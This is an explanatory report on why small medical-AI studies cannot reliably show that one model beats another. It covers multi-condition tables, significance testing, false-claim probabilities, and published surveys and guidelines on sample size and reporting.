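A few dozen people can be enough to show that a signal exists but too few to show clearly which classifier is best. In the fNIRS experiment, the most accurate classifier, a support vector machine, had an accuracy of 72.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 66 to 79 percent. Always answering "rest" would have been right 50 percent of the time. The support vector machine was almost 7 points more accurate than the next best classifier, but after correction for multiple comparisons none of the six pairs of classifiers differed significantly.

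Models that learn from very few patients can also be compared reliably if there are many patients for testing. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, trained models on 10, 20 or 50 patients and tested them on 400. They compared five conventional methods with two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which received the training patients as examples in the prompt. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukaemia.

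With 10 training patients, both language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94, significantly higher than those of every conventional method on all three tasks. With 20, their AUCs were still significantly higher on the sepsis and cancer tasks. The confidence intervals allowed for variation in both the test and training patients, using nine different training sets per task.

In a further experiment, Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes, rescaled the values and removed every mention of the disease. The language models then did no better than the conventional methods, which supports the explanation that they had been using medical knowledge. The models could not have memorised the patients, because the researchers had chosen data sets published after the models' training data ended.

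The evidence comes from three data sets, and both researchers work for the company TinyPred, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison is still far stronger than one on the invented cohort, because the sepsis test sets contained about 63 deaths, which gives an AUC of 0.80 a standard error of 0.035 instead of 0.081. Bigan and Dufour acknowledge that with only 20 patients in total, cross-validation would be very noisy and might not reflect performance on a larger test set. Their result shows that 10 patients can be enough to train a useful model, but it doesn't solve the problem of testing a model on so few.

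### Patients from another hospital

Every split of a cohort reuses the same study's patients. If the hospital sees mostly advanced cases, uses one type of scanner or recruits unusually healthy controls, every training and test set shares that feature. Even if one model ranks higher in a thousand splits, the ranking can reverse at a hospital with milder cases. Only external validation can reveal this, but An and colleagues cite reviews in which 81 to 96 percent of radiomics studies lacked it.

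When a study includes patients from several hospitals, researchers can hold out one hospital at a time. This comes closer than random folds to testing which model would do better at a new hospital, but three hospitals give only three results, and each may depend on that hospital's peculiarities.

An external cohort also has to be large enough to distinguish the models. Suppose a second hospital tests A and B on another 60 patients, 12 of them positive, and the standard error of the difference in AUC is again 0.078. If B's true advantage in AUC is 0.05, B will lead in the second cohort about 74 percent of the time. If the models are equally good, it will lead about half the time. Whether the ranking holds or reverses in a second small cohort is therefore only weak evidence about which model is better.

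Flint and colleagues, like Bigan and Dufour, suggest that researchers share their trained models so that other centres can test them on their own patients without exchanging data. Eight hospitals with cohorts like the invented one would together have 96 positives, about as many as Newcombe's formula requires to measure an AUC of 0.80 to within 0.05. Each hospital's results would also show whether B does better everywhere or only at the hospital that developed it, although with 12 positives each, only large differences between hospitals could be detected.

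## Tables with many conditions, counted wins and averaged rows

If eight hospitals tested the same two models on one disease, they would together have 96 positives for comparing the models. When a table divides the same 96 positives among eight diseases, each comparison has an average of only 12, and readers tend to judge all eight together by counting the bold numbers.

### What eight rows add to one

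If models A and B are equally good on eight conditions, and each row of the table comes from different patients, each row is a coin toss. B then has a 14 percent chance (37/256) of leading in at least six of the eight rows. The chance that either model leads in six or more is 29 percent.

Significance tests on single rows don't settle which model is better. If two models perform equally well and each test has a Type I error rate of 5 percent, at least one of eight independent rows reaches p < 0.05 in 34 percent of tables (1 − 0.95⁸), and at least one significant row favours model B in 18 percent. A result of "significantly better on dementia" is therefore much weaker evidence if the paper tested eight conditions than if it tested only dementia.

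Most papers compare more than two models, so the bold number in a row is the best of several. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If five models each have a true AUC of 0.80, measured with a standard error of 0.08 and independent errors, the bold AUC therefore averages about 0.89, which is 0.09 too high. The runner-up averages 0.84, so the winner appears to lead by 0.05 although all five are equal. Testing the models on the same patients correlates their errors, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 0.09 to about 0.07.

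If five models are equally good, each has a 20 percent chance of topping a given row. In a table with eight independent rows, a new model would top three or more rows 20 percent of the time, and four or more 6 percent of the time. Topping half the rows is therefore stronger evidence that the new model is better when it has four rivals than when it has one, provided the rows are independent.

### Why rows and columns repeat one another

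The rows of such a table are seldom independent. Many clinical data sets label each patient for several conditions, so the same person can be a positive in the row for heart failure and a negative in the row for dementia. One network often predicts all the conditions, and a lucky training run then raises its scores in every row.

Correlation between rows can make lopsided counts of wins much more likely. If two models are equally good and their leads in any two of the eight rows have a correlation of 0.5, each lead behaves like the difference between a quantity specific to that row and a quantity common to all rows. The number of wins then depends only on where the common quantity ranks among nine independent draws from the same distribution, so every count from zero to eight is equally likely. B would win six or more rows in 33 percent of tables, compared with 14 percent if the rows were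 independent. B would win all eight in 11 percent of tables, compared with 0.4 percent.

Shared controls create a milder dependence when there are many of them. Suppose eight diseases, each with 12 positives, use the same 48 healthy controls, and the model gives each control the same score in every row. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the controls account for about 8 percent of the variance of an AUC of 0.80, so the AUCs in two rows can correlate at no more than about 0.08. With 48 positives per disease and only 12 shared controls, the limit rises to 0.57. A few controls who happen to be easy for one model would then raise its AUC on every disease.

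The columns overlap even more. If Model A found one more of the 12 positives in the invented cohort, that one patient would raise its recall from 0.75 to 0.83, its precision from 0.56 to 0.59 and its F1 from 0.64 to 0.69. The 32 cells in a table with eight rows and four metrics are therefore not 32 separate findings.

### Four summaries of one table

Suppose the paper on A and B covers the original cohort and seven more conditions, each with its own patients. The standard errors below are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two models' AUCs, as before.

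| Condition | Patients | Positives | B's lead in AUC | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | +0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | +0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | +0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 240 | 48 | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 240 | 48 | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 240 | 48 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | +0.22 | 0.16 |

B wins six of the eight rows. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.29, the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. Seven wins would give 0.07, so with eight rows the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if one model wins all eight.

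B leads by 0.04 on the macro average. More than two-thirds of that lead comes from condition 8, where B ordered eight more of the 36 positive-negative pairs correctly. Without condition 8, the lead falls to 0.014. Condition 8 has only three positives, yet it accounts for 46 percent of the variance of the average. Such heavy dependence on a few patients is one reason André and colleagues found that macro averages need more patients for a reliable confidence interval. Weighting each condition by its number of positives reduces B's lead to 0.002.

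The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of the size of each lead. It ranks the leads from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the rows that B lost. Those are ranks 1 and 7, which total 8 and give a p-value of 0.20. The test ignores how precisely each lead was measured, so it gives the highest rank to a lead of 0.22 from three positives.

With few rows, Wilcoxon p-values also give little information about the size of the improvement. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tested how well language models decide which studies belong in a medical literature review. Giving the model a second classifier's opinion raised F1 by an average of 0.011 across eight data sets, with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.008. This p-value is 2/256, the smallest an exact test can give with eight pairs. It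 requires a win on every data set, but eight wins of 0.1 would have given the same p-value.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha sensibly used eight pairs in the test, one per data set, although they had 120 fold results for each way of prompting the model. With so few pairs, the test has low power. By their calculation, eight pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain only if the average gain is about as large as its standard deviation across data sets. With five pairs, the two-sided Wilcoxon test can't reach p < 0.05, because even five wins out of five give p = 0.06.

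Sign and Wilcoxon tests treat the conditions as a sample from a larger set and test whether B tends to win on conditions like these. They require rows that don't share patients. Neither test identifies the conditions on which B is better.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Researchers who want to make claims about single rows can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With eight rows, each must reach p < 0.00625. This keeps the chance of any false claim below 5 percent. For a row with a standard error of 0.08, the correction raises the lead needed for significance from 0.16 to 0.22. Model A's AUC is too close to 1 for another model to lead it by that much.

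The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. Researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and declare the first $k$ results significant. If the four smallest of eight p-values were 0.001, 0.010, 0.017 and 0.024, all four would pass, because the limits are 0.006, 0.013, 0.019 and 0.025. Bonferroni would accept only the first. In the invented table the smallest p-value is 0.024, for B's loss on condition 7, and it fails both procedures.

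*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows the procedure at a larger scale. It examines five models that turn a chest X-ray into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier predicts disease. The researchers altered a tiny patch of each test image and measured how much the AUC fell. Three data sets, three diseases and nine kinds of alteration gave 81 comparisons per model. If the alterations had no effect, about four of the 81 would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

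After correction within each model, the five models had 0, 0, 2, 3 and 7 significant results. The model with seven lost an average of 0.0013 in AUC over its 81 comparisons. Two of the three test sets had 11,072 and 27,456 images, enough to detect differences too small for a doctor to notice. Counting significant rows therefore misleads in large studies too, where it can make a trivial effect look widespread.

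In a second experiment, Muthyala and colleagues compared the AUC for large and small lesions for each of the five models and three lesion types. Large lesions had the higher AUC in 14 of the 15 combinations. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.001 if the combinations were independent, but all five models scored the same images, so there are only three sets of lesions.

When they repeated the comparison on individual lesions instead of whole images, large lesions scored higher in 10 of 15 combinations. They attributed the five exceptions to noise. One lesion type had 31 test positives, or about 15 in each size group, and they calculated that a gap below 0.33 would not be detectable there. That argument is sound, but it also applies to the gaps in the expected direction, the largest of which was 0.169 for the same lesion type.

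### Pulling noisy rows toward the common mean

A hierarchical model uses the other rows to decide how far to believe each one. It assumes that B's true leads $\theta_i$ on the different conditions scatter around a common mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that each observed lead $d_i$ scatters around its true value with standard error $s_i$:

$$d_i\sim N(\theta_i,\,s_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2)$$

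The best estimate for a row is then a compromise between its own result and the mean:

$$\hat\theta_i=\hat\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(d_i-\hat\mu),\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i d_i/(\tau^2+s_i^2)}{\sum_i 1/(\tau^2+s_i^2)}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a precise row, whose result barely changes, and close to 0 for a noisy row, whose result moves almost all the way to the mean.

We estimate $\tau$ from the data. We divide each row's squared deviation from the precision-weighted mean by the row's squared standard error, then add up the results. If B had the same true lead in every row, the sum would be about 7, the number of rows minus one. In the invented table it is 9.0, and a standard calculation converts the excess into a $\tau$ of about 0.03. With this $\tau$, the estimated common mean is 0.006, with a standard error of 0.024.

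| Condition | Observed lead | Weight on the row's own result | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | 0.12 | +0.011 |
| 6 | +0.03 | 0.36 | +0.015 |
| 7 | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.028 |
| 8 | +0.22 | 0.03 | +0.014 |

The large win on condition 8 shrinks to about the same size as the other small leads. Condition 7 still stands out because it has 48 positives. Its estimate has a standard error of about 0.028, so under the model the odds that A is truly better there are roughly five to one.

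Eight rows are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. If it were 0.08, the estimates would be +0.058 for condition 8 and −0.068 for condition 7. A careful analysis shows the results for several values of $\tau$, or averages over them with a Bayesian model. The method also assumes there was no prior reason to expect a particular condition to differ. If B's training data had included no recordings from patients with condition 7, pulling that row toward the others would hide a predictable failure. When rows share patients, the statistical model has to include the correlation between their errors.

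### Twenty-three tasks and nine models

In *FOCUS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on images of frozen tissue, the kind pathologists examine during brain surgery. They compared it with eight other models on 11 tasks of diagnosis and 12 of predicting molecular changes in the tumour. On the test patients from their own hospital, FOCUS had the highest AUC in all 23 tasks.

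Such a sweep would be practically impossible by chance if the tasks were independent, but they aren't. The diagnostic tasks reuse the same 694 test slides, with each task covering a smaller part of the set. The molecular tasks overlap too. Two of them involve predicting an IDH mutation and a chromosome loss called 1p/19q, which together define one of the tumour types in a diagnostic task.

The Wilcoxon test has the same problem. Liu and colleagues used it across tasks and report P < 0.001 for the diagnostic ones. The smallest exact p-value with 11 pairs is 2/2,048, just under 0.001, and any model that wins all 11 reaches it. If the leads had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, a model would win all 11 tasks against an equally good rival in 8 percent of studies. Some of the wins are tiny, such as 0.956 against 0.955 and 0.736 against 0.734, and the widest lead over the runner-up is 0.067.

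In the results from another hospital, a few slides changed which model had the higher average. Over ten molecular tasks, FOCUS averaged 0.902 and the runner-up, H-Optimus-0, averaged 0.871. One of those tasks had a single positive slide and another had two. Without these two tasks, the order reverses, with FOCUS at 0.893 and H-Optimus-0 at 0.901. Over only the five tasks with at least five slides in each class, FOCUS averages 0.828 and H-Optimus-0 averages 0.865. Each task has at most 21 slides, which is too few to rank the models by any of these averages.

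Two further molecular tasks had no positive slides at that hospital, so AUC was undefined and Liu and colleagues used accuracy to count first places. In one task, all nine models scored 1.000. In the other, Phikon-v2 won with 1.000 and FOCUS scored 0.316. A model that calls every slide negative scores 1.000 on such a row, and Phikon-v2 had found none of the 17 positive slides for this second task in the first hospital's test set. The intervals also fail on small rows. For a task with three positive slides, the interval around FOCUS's AUC runs from 1.000 to 1.000.

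Liu and colleagues were more cautious with another comparison. On cancers outside the brain, FOCUS beat its rivals in 49 of 63 comparisons. Treating these as independent coin tosses would give a p-value of about 0.00001. But they aren't independent, because they come from the same nine tasks and seven rivals, and the tests across tasks showed no significant difference.

The strongest support for FOCUS comes from patients treated later at its own hospital, whose slides went through a different scanner. On these patients it averaged 0.866 over the 12 molecular tasks, against 0.832 for the next-best model, and most of the tasks had 196 slides. These results are better evidence of a modest average advantage at that hospital than of a win on any particular task.

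### The case for rows and the case for one test

An average can hide a condition on which a model does poorly. At the second hospital, FOCUS averaged 0.915 over the 11 diagnostic tasks, and the 11 rows for a rival called CRISP average 0.903. But in separating meningiomas from similar tumours, one of the best-measured tasks in the table with 72 and 91 slides, CRISP scored 0.955 and FOCUS 0.867, and their intervals don't overlap. That row is more useful than the average to a pathologist who mostly sees suspected meningiomas. FOCUS's higher average also depends on a task with only six positives, ependymomas, where it led CRISP by 0.21. Without that task, CRISP is ahead by 0.922 to 0.913.

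The average also does not show errors at a fixed threshold. In the first hospital's test set, FOCUS had the highest AUC for lymphoma, a tumour that surgeons should usually not remove extensively, but it found only four of the ten lymphomas, while CRISP found seven.

A single test on the average of the rows has more power than a test on each row. A test on one row with 12 positives can reliably detect only a lead of about 0.22. The average of eight independent rows of that size has a standard error of 0.028, so a test on it can detect a lead of about 0.08, and it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But a significant average doesn't mean that B is better on each condition. That claim needs a significant result in every row, and if each of eight independent tests had 80 percent power, all eight would be significant in only 17 percent of studies.

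A paper can report one main result and still show the diseases behind it. *EXACT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one overall AUC for 18 abnormalities on chest CT scans, 0.830 with an interval from 0.822 to 0.837, and also plots the AUC and prevalence of each disease. The choice of primary metric still affects the paper's conclusion. When further training raised the overall AUC on scans from an American hospital system from 0.728 to 0.734, the gain was significant for AUC (P < 0.001) but not for F1 (P = 0.105).

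For a small study, the main analysis can be a bootstrap that redraws patients instead of rows.

1. Before seeing results, fix the main rival, the metric, the weight of each condition and the smallest number of positives that a condition needs to enter the average.
2. Redraw patients from the whole study, keeping the number of positives in each condition about the same.
3. Recalculate every row for both models on the drawn patients, and average the leads with the fixed weights.
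4. Report the percentile interval of these averages.

When patients are redrawn, a patient who counts in four rows enters or leaves all four together, so the interval allows for shared patients and controls. Redrawing tasks, as Liu and colleagues did for their average differences, instead measures how much the average would change with a different list of tasks. For cross-validated scores, redrawing patients still omits the variation from training on different people.

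The per-condition table comes next and includes the conditions too small for the average. Each row should list the number of positives, both models' scores, the lead with its interval, and the hierarchical estimate. In the invented table, B leads by 0.04 in the macro average over all eight conditions, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.10. If the researchers had required at least ten positives per condition, the lead would be 0.014, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.06. In both cases, the researchers should report that neither model is clearly better overall and that A may be better on condition 7.

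## Surveys of how published papers support claims of superiority

Few published papers report a confidence interval for the winning model's lead. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in an image). Two researchers read each paper independently, and two others helped settle disagreements. More than 80 percent of the papers claimed that the new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13 percent of the classification papers and 10 percent of the segmentation papers ran a significance test.

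The leads behind these claims were small. In classification, the median gap in accuracy between the two best methods was 0.01. About two-thirds of the classification papers used a test set, with a median of 500 images, so a typical lead amounted to five more images classified correctly. More than half of all papers reported no measure of uncertainty. Of the classification papers that did, 51 percent reported a standard deviation, which was never measured on a separate test set, and 12 percent reported a confidence interval.

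*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same group, covered only the 221 segmentation papers and found that just one reported confidence intervals. The group then reconstructed the missing intervals. Segmentation papers usually report the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a model's outline overlaps an expert's, from 0 to 1. In the results of a past competition, the mean of this score predicted its spread across images fairly well, so the group fitted a curve to that relationship and checked it on 56 other competitions.

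Among the 77 papers with enough information, the median interval around the winner's score was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between winner and runner-up. In 65 percent of these papers, the runner-up's mean lay inside the winner's interval. A paired comparison could still have shown a difference between the two methods, and the group examined that question in 2025.

### From a results table to the probability of a false claim

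The 2025 review by Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper, the probability that the runner-up was truly at least as accurate as the winner. On each test image, both models can be right, only the winner, only the runner-up, or neither. The winner is truly more accurate if images that only it gets right are more common than images that only the runner-up gets right.

1. Estimate how many of the $n$ test images only one model got right. If the reported accuracies are $\hat p_B$ and $\hat p_A$, and both models were right on a share $c$ of the images, then

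$$b=n(\hat p_B-c),\qquad a=n(\hat p_A-c)$$

2. Assume beforehand that every possible combination of true shares for the four groups is equally likely. Statisticians call this a flat prior.
3. Update that assumption with the counts. This gives a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to one. Its parameters are $b+1$, $a+1$ and $n-a-b+2$, and the last of these combines the images on which the models were both right or both wrong.
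4. Draw many sets of shares from this distribution. The probability of a false claim is the proportion of draws in which A's share is at least as large as B's.

The images on which the models agree don't affect the result, so the probability can also be calculated exactly as the chance of getting at least $b+1$ heads in $a+b+1$ tosses of a fair coin.

Papers almost never report $c$, which Christodoulou and colleagues call model congruence. They used a value from their own experiments with five types of model on 12 medical imaging tasks, where the median was 0.67 and the middle half of the values ran from 0.47 to 0.83. If the accuracies reported in a paper made that value impossible, they used the nearest possible one.

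In the invented cohort of 60 patients, B misclassifies 7 and A misclassifies 10, so both models are right on at least 43 patients, or 72 percent. The borrowed 0.67 is therefore impossible, and the method would use 0.72. That gives $b=10$ and $a=7$, and the probability that B's lead in accuracy is a false claim equals the probability of at least 11 heads in 18 tosses, which is 24 percent. If A also misclassified every patient whom B misclassified, $b$ would be 3 and $a$ would be 0, and the probability of a false claim would be 6 percent. However much the errors overlap, this probability is above 5 percent.

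Among the 43 classification papers with enough information, 86 percent had a probability above 5 percent that their claim of superiority was false, and 58 percent had one above 30 percent. For the 131 eligible segmentation papers, the figures were 53 and 25 percent. The probabilities tended to be lower for segmentation papers even though their median test set had only 62 images. Christodoulou and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in each segmented image, which gets a score based on thousands of pixels instead of being marked right or wrong.

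They also calculated that showing the typical gain of 0.01 in accuracy takes at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median of 500. For example, if two models have accuracies of 0.74 and 0.73 and a congruence of 0.67, the probability of a false claim is 27 percent with 500 images and 4 percent with 4,000.

### What the 86 percent means

A claim of superiority can be true even when the probability that the runner-up is at least as good exceeds 5 percent. The method's probabilities imply that the runner-up would truly be at least as good in 8 to 16 of the 43 classification papers, or 19 to 38 percent. The low end uses the lowest probability in each paper's band, and the high end uses the highest, capped at 50 percent because the winner scored higher. Most of the claimed winners were therefore probably better, but readers can't tell which ones.

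The 5 percent threshold is also more lenient than a two-sided test at 0.05. With a flat prior, the probability of a false claim is close to the one-sided p-value, so a paper just below the threshold would have a two-sided p-value of nearly 0.10. With only 43 papers, the Wilson interval around 86 percent runs from 73 to 93 percent.

The borrowed congruence values are a more serious weakness. Congruence depends on the models' accuracy and on whether they make the same mistakes, so a value measured on one set of tasks doesn't transfer easily to another. For example, if two models have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 on 500 images, they make 50 and 55 errors. The table shows how the probability of a false claim depends on how many of these errors they share.

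| Errors shared by both models | Congruence | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 31 percent |
| 25 | 0.84 | 25 percent |
| 40 | 0.87 | 16 percent |
| 50 | 0.89 | 2 percent |

The median congruence of 0.67 is impossible for these accuracies, so the method would substitute 0.79, which assumes that the two models never misclassify the same image. Even models with unrelated errors would both misclassify five or six of the same images, and real models probably share many more errors, because some images are hard for every model.

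Christodoulou and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with congruences of 0.47 and 0.83. In this example, however, those values give probabilities of 31 and 27 percent, only a small part of the possible range. Their estimate that 58 percent of the papers had a probability above 30 percent may therefore be too high. Their finding about the 5 percent threshold is more secure, because the probability in the example drops below 5 percent only if the models share at least 49 of the winner's 50 errors.

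The method covers accuracy, which 72 percent of the classification papers reported. It would also work for recall, which is accuracy among the positives. In the invented cohort, A finds two more of the 12 positives than B, and the formula gives a probability of 13 to 25 percent that B's true recall is at least as high as A's. F1 and AUC are not shares of correctly classified patients, so the formula applies to neither. The analysis did not cover papers that report only these metrics.

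The survey also excluded papers that used only cross-validation, because its formula assumes two finished models and a separate test set. This left out many studies like the one on the invented cohort. Their claims are probably no more reliable, since their cohorts are often small. The formula also understates the probability of a false claim when several images come from one patient.

Finally, the calculation uses the reported accuracies as given. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that leakage and repeated testing on the same images can give a new method an unfair advantage, which the calculation would not detect. Even a very low calculated probability of a false claim would be meaningless for a paper with leakage. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that documented leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

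### Adding the variation between training runs

The same model trained with different random seeds can perform differently on new patients. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) added this variation to the false-claim calculation. Earlier studies that trained the same medical imaging models several times found standard deviations in performance between 0.002 and 0.024 across runs, and Sanchez and colleagues used 0.01 for each model.

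In their segmentation formula, the variance of the lead becomes

$$SE^2_{\text{new}}=SE^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across training runs. For classification, they varied the reported accuracies by the same amount. The added part doesn't shrink as the test set grows. With $\delta=0.01$ for both models, it gives the lead a standard deviation of 0.014 even with unlimited test images. A lead of 0.01 would then have a 24 percent probability of being false, and only leads above 0.023 would fall below 5 percent.

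With realistic test sets, the required lead was more than 0.03. With fewer than 300 test images, even a lead of 0.06 in accuracy could have a probability above 5 percent. A test set eight times as large was enough for a lead of 0.01 in the original calculation, but it is no longer enough.

This variation should be included in the calculation when comparing learning procedures, but not when choosing between two finished models. Researchers can reduce it by training each model several times. With five runs per model and the same $\delta$, the lead needed with unlimited test images falls from 0.023 to about 0.010.

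The value of 0.01 is also uncertain. It came partly from AUCs, although the classification simulation used accuracy, and the test sets had at most 188 cases. On 91 patients, an accuracy difference of 0.01 is about one patient, so part of the measured variation may come from chance in the test set, which the original formula already accounts for. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets.

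In the invented cohort, if the two models disagree on 17 patients, including the training variation raises the standard error of B's lead in accuracy only from 0.068 to 0.070. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of patients, unless training on 48 patients makes the models much less stable than those in the published studies.

### Cross-validated comparisons in leading journals

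Zeng and colleagues surveyed the cross-validated studies that the MICCAI calculation left out. They searched for biomedical papers published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal) of at least 15. They expected these journals to have the strictest statistical review.

The search found 2,400 studies, of which 1,875 compared the performance of models. Of these, 1,008 (54 percent) showed no clear sign of a significance test or a confidence interval. Some compared only the scores, and others described their methods too vaguely to tell whether they had used either.

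Of the remaining 867 studies, 602 had an unclear procedure or didn't use results from the folds. Another 54 gave only confidence intervals, usually without explaining how they calculated them, and one used a test that was invalid for another reason. Of the 210 studies left, 204 (97 percent) used tests that treat folds as independent, which had far too many Type I errors in the simulations. Of the other six, four used the corrected t-test, one used the 5×2 test and one used a variant of the method that counts how many folds each model wins.

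The 97 percent applies to the 210 studies that described their tests clearly, about 11 percent of those that compared models. Zeng and colleagues also caution that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. If there is no leakage, the average score across folds is still a reasonable estimate, and a large enough lead would remain significant under a valid test. They estimate that the problem affects thousands of studies and acknowledge using such tests in their own earlier work.

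The share of invalid tests showed no detectable change over the five years and no association with the journal's impact factor, its policies on rigour, or whether the researchers shared data and code. Among fields with at least ten studies, neuroscience had the lowest share, at 84 percent, but the differences between fields were not significant.

With only six valid tests in the sample, these comparisons had little power. For example, all 16 studies that shared only data, only code or neither used invalid tests, but a random group of 16 would contain no valid test about 63 percent of the time. The survey rules out a strong effect of journal policy or open data, but not a modest one. It does show that even strict journals publish almost no valid tests of this kind.

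Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a gap in knowledge, because few biomedical courses teach the dependence between folds. Sharing code doesn't help if neither the researchers nor the reviewers know that the test is wrong. Zeng and colleagues recommend that papers state the number of folds and repeats, the exact test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how many values it used. With 100 repeats of five-fold cross-validation, the test might use 100 averages or 500 fold scores, and a reader can't check the p-value without knowing which.

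### Too few patients to develop a model

Other reviews have examined whether researchers had enough patients to develop a model. They compare each sample size with the minimum that Riley and colleagues propose for logistic regression, which is the number needed to keep overfitting small and estimate the overall risk precisely. More flexible models usually need more patients, so this minimum is a lenient standard for machine learning.

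*Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) examined studies published in December 2022 that used machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome in cancer patients. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined radiomics papers published in seven leading radiology journals in 2023.

| | Cancer prediction, Tsegaye and colleagues | Radiomics, Zhong and colleagues |
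|---|---|---|
| Studies | 36 | 116 |
| Studies that justified their sample size | 1 | 11 |
| Studies with enough training patients | 5 of the 17 that could be checked | 12 of 116 |
| Median number of training patients | 310 | 150 |
| Median number of patients in internal test sets | 176 | 70 |

The cancer study that justified its sample size used a learning curve, a plot of the model's errors against the number of patients. Among the 17 studies that could be checked, the median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome. In radiomics, the median training set was 268 patients below the minimum.

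The radiomics shortfall is probably larger than that. The minimum sample size grows with the number of features a model considers, and Zhong and colleagues counted only the features in the final model, typically 14. Radiomics researchers often select these from hundreds of extracted features. Zhong and colleagues decided against counting all of them because the required sample sizes would have been unrealistic.

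The sizes of the test sets suggest that most studies in the two reviews could not compare models, though neither review assessed this. Among the cancer studies that reported how many test patients had the outcome, the median was 42. Detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 takes about 220 such patients if the two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.5. Yet the typical cancer study developed eight models, and one developed 64. In the radiomics studies, the median internal test set had 70 patients, barely more than the invented cohort.

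External validation doesn't solve the problem of a small training set. OC Academy's *Is Your AI Lying?* (2026), a short article for doctors, summarises a 2026 paper in *European Radiology* by Kocak and colleagues, *Externally validated yet undertrained*. All the radiomics models in that study had external validation, but nearly 90 percent had too few training patients, with a median shortfall of about 200. The article gives little detail about the method, but the result is close to that of the review by Zhong and colleagues, in which 104 of 116 studies (90 percent) fell short.

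### What guidelines and regulators recommend

TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, dates from 2015. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) replaced it with a 27-item checklist that covers both regression and machine learning. The checklist is meant to make reporting complete and accurate so that readers can judge a study's methods.

TRIPOD directs researchers to explain how they arrived at their sample size. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, TRIPOD also recommends reporting at least calibration and discrimination (which AUC measures), with confidence intervals. A paper on the invented cohort could meet this minimum for AUC by giving one interval per model, without giving an interval for B's lead.

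PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the risk of bias in completed studies. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, describes its 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. An answer of "no" or "probably no" to an evaluation question points to a high risk of bias. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the questions on analysis cover sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting. A reviewer applying these questions to the invented cohort would very likely object to its size before looking at any score.

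Regulators also want to see how uncertain results are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which AI medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and more than 530 of the first 692 it authorised were for medical imaging. Christodoulou and colleagues say several FDA rules and guidance documents stress variability and confidence intervals. They also quote FDA staff, who warned in a paper that many developers may not appreciate the importance of statistical analysis.

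The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is a nonbinding draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices throughout their life cycle. The FDA reviews products, so a paper can call its model superior without the agency's approval.

Christodoulou and colleagues suggest borrowing the superiority margin from clinical trials. Researchers would decide beforehand how large a gain must be to matter to patients, and claim superiority only if the whole interval around the lead lies above that margin. This would also prevent claims based on tiny but statistically significant leads in very large studies. With a margin of 0.02 in AUC, B's interval from −0.11 to 0.19 would not support a claim of superiority.

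### Little evidence of change

Older guidelines had little visible effect on practice. In the cancer review, only seven of the 36 studies mentioned any reporting guideline or related tool, and five of those used TRIPOD. None of the seven justified its sample size, although TRIPOD had included this item since 2015. In an earlier review that Tsegaye and colleagues cite, five of 62 cancer studies justified their sample size.

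Cancer studies in journals that recommend reporting guidelines weren't noticeably more likely to use one. Of the 12 studies in journals whose instructions mentioned guidelines, one used a guideline, compared with six of the other 24. These numbers are too small to show that the instructions have no effect, but they are no evidence that mentioning guidelines is enough. The MICCAI conference also had a checklist that asked for a measure of variation alongside the mean, and more than half of its 2023 papers gave none.

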